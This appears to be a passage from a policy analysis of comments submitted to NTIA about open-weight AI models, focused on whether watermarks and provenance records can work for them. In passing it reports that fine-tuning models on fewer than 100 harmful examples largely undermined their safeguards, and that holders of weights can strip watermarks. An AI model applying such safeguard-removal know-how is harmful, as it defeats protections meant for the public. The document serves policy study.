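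Neither company supplied figures, such as downloads before and after a removal, but Hugging Face gave examples of models whose use it had limited (page 15). These included GPT4chan, which tended to produce harassing text, and models that imitate a person's voice or likeness without consent. Hugging Face also acknowledged that some developers release weights through torrents, as xAI did with its Grok model (page 4). Both companies can be right, because removing a model from the largest site makes it harder for casual users to find, while a determined person can still get it elsewhere.

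Hugging Face requires documentation for any model with more than 10,000 downloads (page 17), which shows that a host can set conditions for models. None of the rules it described depends on whether a model marks its output, and it did not propose refusing models that don't. Meta suggested that hosts could tell users whether a model had met accepted industry benchmarks (page 42). A host could in principle also tell users whether a model watermarks its output, although Meta did not suggest this.

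A model-sharing platform could check some watermarks more easily than others. It can see whether the published code includes a watermarking module, but not whether people leave it on after downloading. It could test a watermark trained into the model by generating samples, if the developer gave it access to a detector. Hugging Face wrote that these platforms set their rules for the model and not for each use (page 4), and California's later law takes a similar approach.

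Stability AI, which had the most developed idea for online platforms, suggested on page 11 that social networks, search engines and streaming services use watermarks, metadata and other signals to decide whether to promote, demote or block content. It added in a footnote that a missing mark can also be informative. For example, a social network could review realistic images from new or unverified accounts by default, unless trusted metadata confirmed where they came from.

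Stability AI's proposal was the only one from the five companies that would deal with unmarked images from a model on someone's own computer, because it does not need the maker's cooperation. However, the network would also delay many genuine photographs that lack a provenance record, including those from a first-time user who has just witnessed something important. Limiting the reviews to new and unverified accounts would delay fewer genuine photographs, but would also miss fakes from established accounts. Stability AI did not estimate how many images a network would have to review.

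Meta could have provided such an estimate from its own networks but did not, nor did it discuss how those networks should treat marked or unmarked content. On page 41, it advised the government to build agreement around voluntary initiatives instead of passing binding laws at that time. Its examples included the AI Elections Accord, which technology companies had announced in Munich the month before, and the Partnership on AI's framework for synthetic media. Meta named both without saying what they require or how they would apply to open models.

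## What civil society groups and academics told NTIA

Three of the comments NTIA received from academics and think tanks do not mention watermarks or content provenance. They came from a group of researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other institutions, a working group on AI policy, and the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that opposes special rules for open models. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) mentions watermarks on page 9, in the passage on research that NTIA quoted in its report.

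Academics made the most direct argument about marking in two papers published before NTIA's deadline, not in the comment they filed. The other relevant arguments are about safeguards, misuse or free speech in general, so applying them to marking requires an inference.

### The case against watermark mandates

*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023, p. 8), noted that the United States, Canada, China and the G7 had all emphasized provenance techniques such as watermarking in their AI rules or voluntary codes. But it said that watermarks for language models do not persist when someone modifies the model, for example by fine-tuning it, and that they work only if users follow certain steps. Developers who publish weights cannot control whether people modify the model or follow those steps, so a duty to ensure provenance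 for everything people later make with it may be "technically infeasible" for them.

They suggested tracking the provenance of trustworthy content instead, because only people acting in good faith would need to take part. On page 9 they added that strict provenance requirements could suppress the development of open models, and they asked policymakers to consult open developers first.

The claim that watermarks do not persist was reasonable in 2023 but is now too strong, because newer text watermarks, such as the one by Xue and colleagues, partly survive changes to the model. The claim also covers only language models, so it does not apply to image watermarks such as Stable Signature.

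The argument is strongest against requiring developers to guarantee that every later user will keep a mark, which they cannot do. Developers can still train a mark into the weights before release. Bommasani and colleagues gave no reason why this smaller duty would be infeasible, although it would cost money and might reduce quality.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made the same distinction more explicit in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wrote that open developers would struggle to comply with proposals on liability and watermarking if governments interpreted them strictly, as applying to the original developer "independent of how the model is adapted or used downstream". Like Google, they argued that these developers have little ability to monitor, moderate or prohibit what users do.

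A month later, 21 researchers, including nine of the brief's ten authors, signed a comment published by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). On page 5 they repeated the warning that liability for downstream harm could discourage open development, but they left out the matching warning about watermarks. They cited both papers, so NTIA's staff could have found the argument by following the footnotes.

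### Common rules and unequal burdens

Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) argued in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute* that openness is a spectrum, since developers can publish code, weights, training information or some mix of these. They said regulators should therefore write common rules and technical standards for all foundation models instead of sorting them into open and closed (page 6).

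Bommasani and colleagues had warned that a rule worded the same for everyone can still put "asymmetric compliance burdens" on open developers (page 3). A rule requiring a mark on everything a model produces would have this effect. A company with a closed model could comply by changing the software on its own servers, but a developer of an open model could not comply, because some users would remove the mark. If the rule covered only what companies generate on their own services, both kinds of developer could comply easily, but people could still use downloaded models to produce unmarked content.

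A third option is to require every developer to use the most durable mark available for its type of release. Open and closed developers would then have the same duty, but open developers would do more work for a weaker result. Someone would also have to decide which marks are good enough and update that decision as research improves.

### Free speech and the punishment of misuse

In *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) gave the Abundance Institute's case against regulating models. They argued that the First Amendment protects publishing model weights as speech, as a federal court had held for encryption source code in the 1990s (pages 10 and 11). They also wrote that if the government requires developers to make models respond to prompts in ways the government prefers, courts should apply strict scrutiny,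 the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass (page 12).

They did not apply either argument to watermarks. The first would probably matter more, because a law banning the release of models without a watermark would restrict the publication of weights. The second fits less well, because a trained-in text watermark changes which words a model tends to produce but does not push its output toward any opinion. CDT also warned that some of the content people worry about may be protected speech (page 26), so a rule on how platforms treat such content could face a challenge too.

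Chilson and Whitehair wanted the law to punish harmful uses of AI after they happen, whether the model is open or closed. They compared AI models to electricity, saying that governments do not restrict power generation to stop people from using it to broadcast lies (page 17). Under this approach, a person who used a fake recording to commit fraud would be guilty whether or not the recording had a mark.

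This approach depends on finding the person responsible. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce on Open Foundation AI Models* (2024) pointed out that immediate open release makes it harder to identify people who misuse a model and hold them accountable (page 2). Watermarks would help only a little, because everyone who downloads the same weights gets the same trained-in mark. The mark can show which model made an image but not who used it.

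### Removable safeguards and the decision to release

Withers (2024) argued for restricting weights on the grounds that nobody can take back a release, in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a defense and foreign policy think tank. Like OpenAI and Google, he warned that people who have the weights can remove a provider's safeguards, which would include a generation-time watermark.

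The think tank's published excerpts from his response do not mention marking, however, and his main worries were cyberattacks and China's access to American technology. He suggested that the United States might encourage the spread of models about as good as China's, or slightly better, while discouraging the spread of its most advanced capabilities. Such a policy would not cover the small image generators.

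The AI Policy and Governance Working Group proposed milder measures, short delays and tests before release in proportion to the risk, and called them "precautionary friction" (page 3). It also recommended trying staged release, in which a developer gives access to more people over time. The group listed threats to "information integrity" among the known risks of open models (page 6), but did not suggest watermarks as a response.

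A delay before release would still help with watermarking, because after release the developer can no longer change every copy of the model. During the delay, outside testers could fine-tune, compress and merge the model to see whether its watermark survives, and the developer could then train a stronger one.

### Acting where content spreads

CDT wrote that harmful content was not the focus of NTIA's inquiry and gave it about a page (pages 25 and 26). It doubted that developers could deal with such content inside the model, because safeguards are fragile in both open and closed models. In one experiment it cited, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo on fewer than 100 harmful examples and largely undermined the safeguards of both (page 16). CDT concluded that it may make sense to stop harmful content at "distribution chokepoints, such as social networks".

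The comparison is fair for a model's trained refusals but not for watermarks. Customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API, and the altered model still runs on OpenAI's computers, so the company could watermark all the model's output. Closed models therefore have a clear advantage in watermarking, even if their refusals are just as easy to break.

Stanford HAI also preferred to act downstream, and recommended better "tracing of downstream model usage" (page 3). This could mean finding out which products and services use a model, which is different from tracing a particular picture to its source. A regulator could have a complete list of the businesses that use Stable Diffusion and still be unable to trace an anonymous image.

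Reason Foundation's *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024) opposed regulating openness but called for policymakers to help industry standardize and deploy systems for detecting AI. A shared standard would make watermarks easier to detect, since a platform otherwise needs a separate detector, and often a secret key, for each developer's mark. It would not help with unmarked content, for which a platform would have to rely on software that estimates from the content itself whether AI produced it, on user reports, or on signed records attached to genuine files.

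NTIA also saw merit in acting where content is distributed, but platforms cannot check content that reaches people by other means. The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire reached voters by telephone, so no social network could check them for a watermark or show a signed record of their origin.

### How much is lost without marks

Several of these groups wanted NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk. The *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), which CDT and Mozilla drafted, argued, for example, that anyone who claims disinformation campaigns are easier with open models should compare those models with closed ones such as the image generator DALL-E 3.

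Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for such a comparison. The analyst identifies the threat, measures the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defenses. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defenses could reduce it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to cyberattacks and intimate images, but an analyst can also use them to ask what society loses if open models cannot carry reliable marks.

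For some harms the loss is small, because the origin of the content hardly matters. Bommasani and colleagues noted that a targeted phishing email is usually dangerous because of the malware that comes with it, and that browsers, operating systems and mail filters block much of this malware (pages 6 and 7). These defenses work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the email.

The loss may also be small for political disinformation. CDT pointed out that false content was already cheap to produce and need not be synthetic (page 26). A real photograph with a false caption would pass any test for AI watermarks. Bommasani and colleagues thought that spreading the material, not making it, was the hard part of an influence campaign (page 6). Closed tools can also make convincing fakes, and their watermarks can fail when someone crops an image or rewrites a text. CDT listed three scandals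 from early 2024 that involved closed tools: the Taylor Swift images, the Biden calls, and sexualized images of children on the stock-photo site Shutterstock (page 17).

However, CDT acknowledged that its examples also support the other side, because the companies involved could respond. Microsoft changed its filters after the Swift images, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs blocked the user behind the Biden calls, and Shutterstock removed the images of children. No company can do the same for a model that people run themselves (page 18). Bommasani and colleagues made a related point about closed voice-cloning services, which can require a credit card and trace a recording to the customer who made it (page 7). If the watermark on such a recording fails, the company may still have its own records, but no company keeps records of what people make with an open model on a home computer.

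The strongest reply to the marginal-risk argument is that people can switch tools. In a made-up example, a social network receives 1,000 fakes, 600 from closed tools and 400 from open models. If it detects the marks on 80% of the closed fakes, it catches 480. If the open models also had marks, and 20% of those survived removal attempts, it would catch another 80. The lack of marks on open models then looks like a modest loss.

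Now suppose marking works well enough that the people behind 500 of the closed fakes move to open models. The network catches 80 of the 100 remaining closed fakes and none of the 900 open ones. If open models were also marked and 20% of those marks survived, it would catch 180 of the 900. Unmarked open models therefore also make marking closed ones less useful, and a comparison based on today's fakes would miss this effect.

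Switching is already fairly easy for images, since many prominent open generators can run on an iPhone or a MacBook, according to Kapoor and colleagues. Their framework can account for switching, because analysts using it must state their assumptions about how quickly malicious users adapt. But the size of the effect depends on how many people would switch, and many who make fakes may not know or care about watermarks.

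The evidence of marginal risk is strongest for the abusive imagery that NTIA singled out. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable risk for intimate images made without consent, partly because people with no technical skill can use a model that someone else has fine-tuned. They favored action against specially tailored models and the images themselves. They cited Stop NCII, a nonprofit that coordinates the removal of known images across platforms without requiring a watermark, as an example.

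They also warned that people will continue to misuse models already released, even if future ones have robust safeguards. This limits what any new marking rule could achieve. Withers argued that the effect of releasing a particular model eventually diminishes as developers release more capable ones. That is a reason to mark new models, because people who want the best quality will tend to switch to them. Marking new models would help less with intimate images, since someone who wants to humiliate a classmate can keep using an old model that is good enough.
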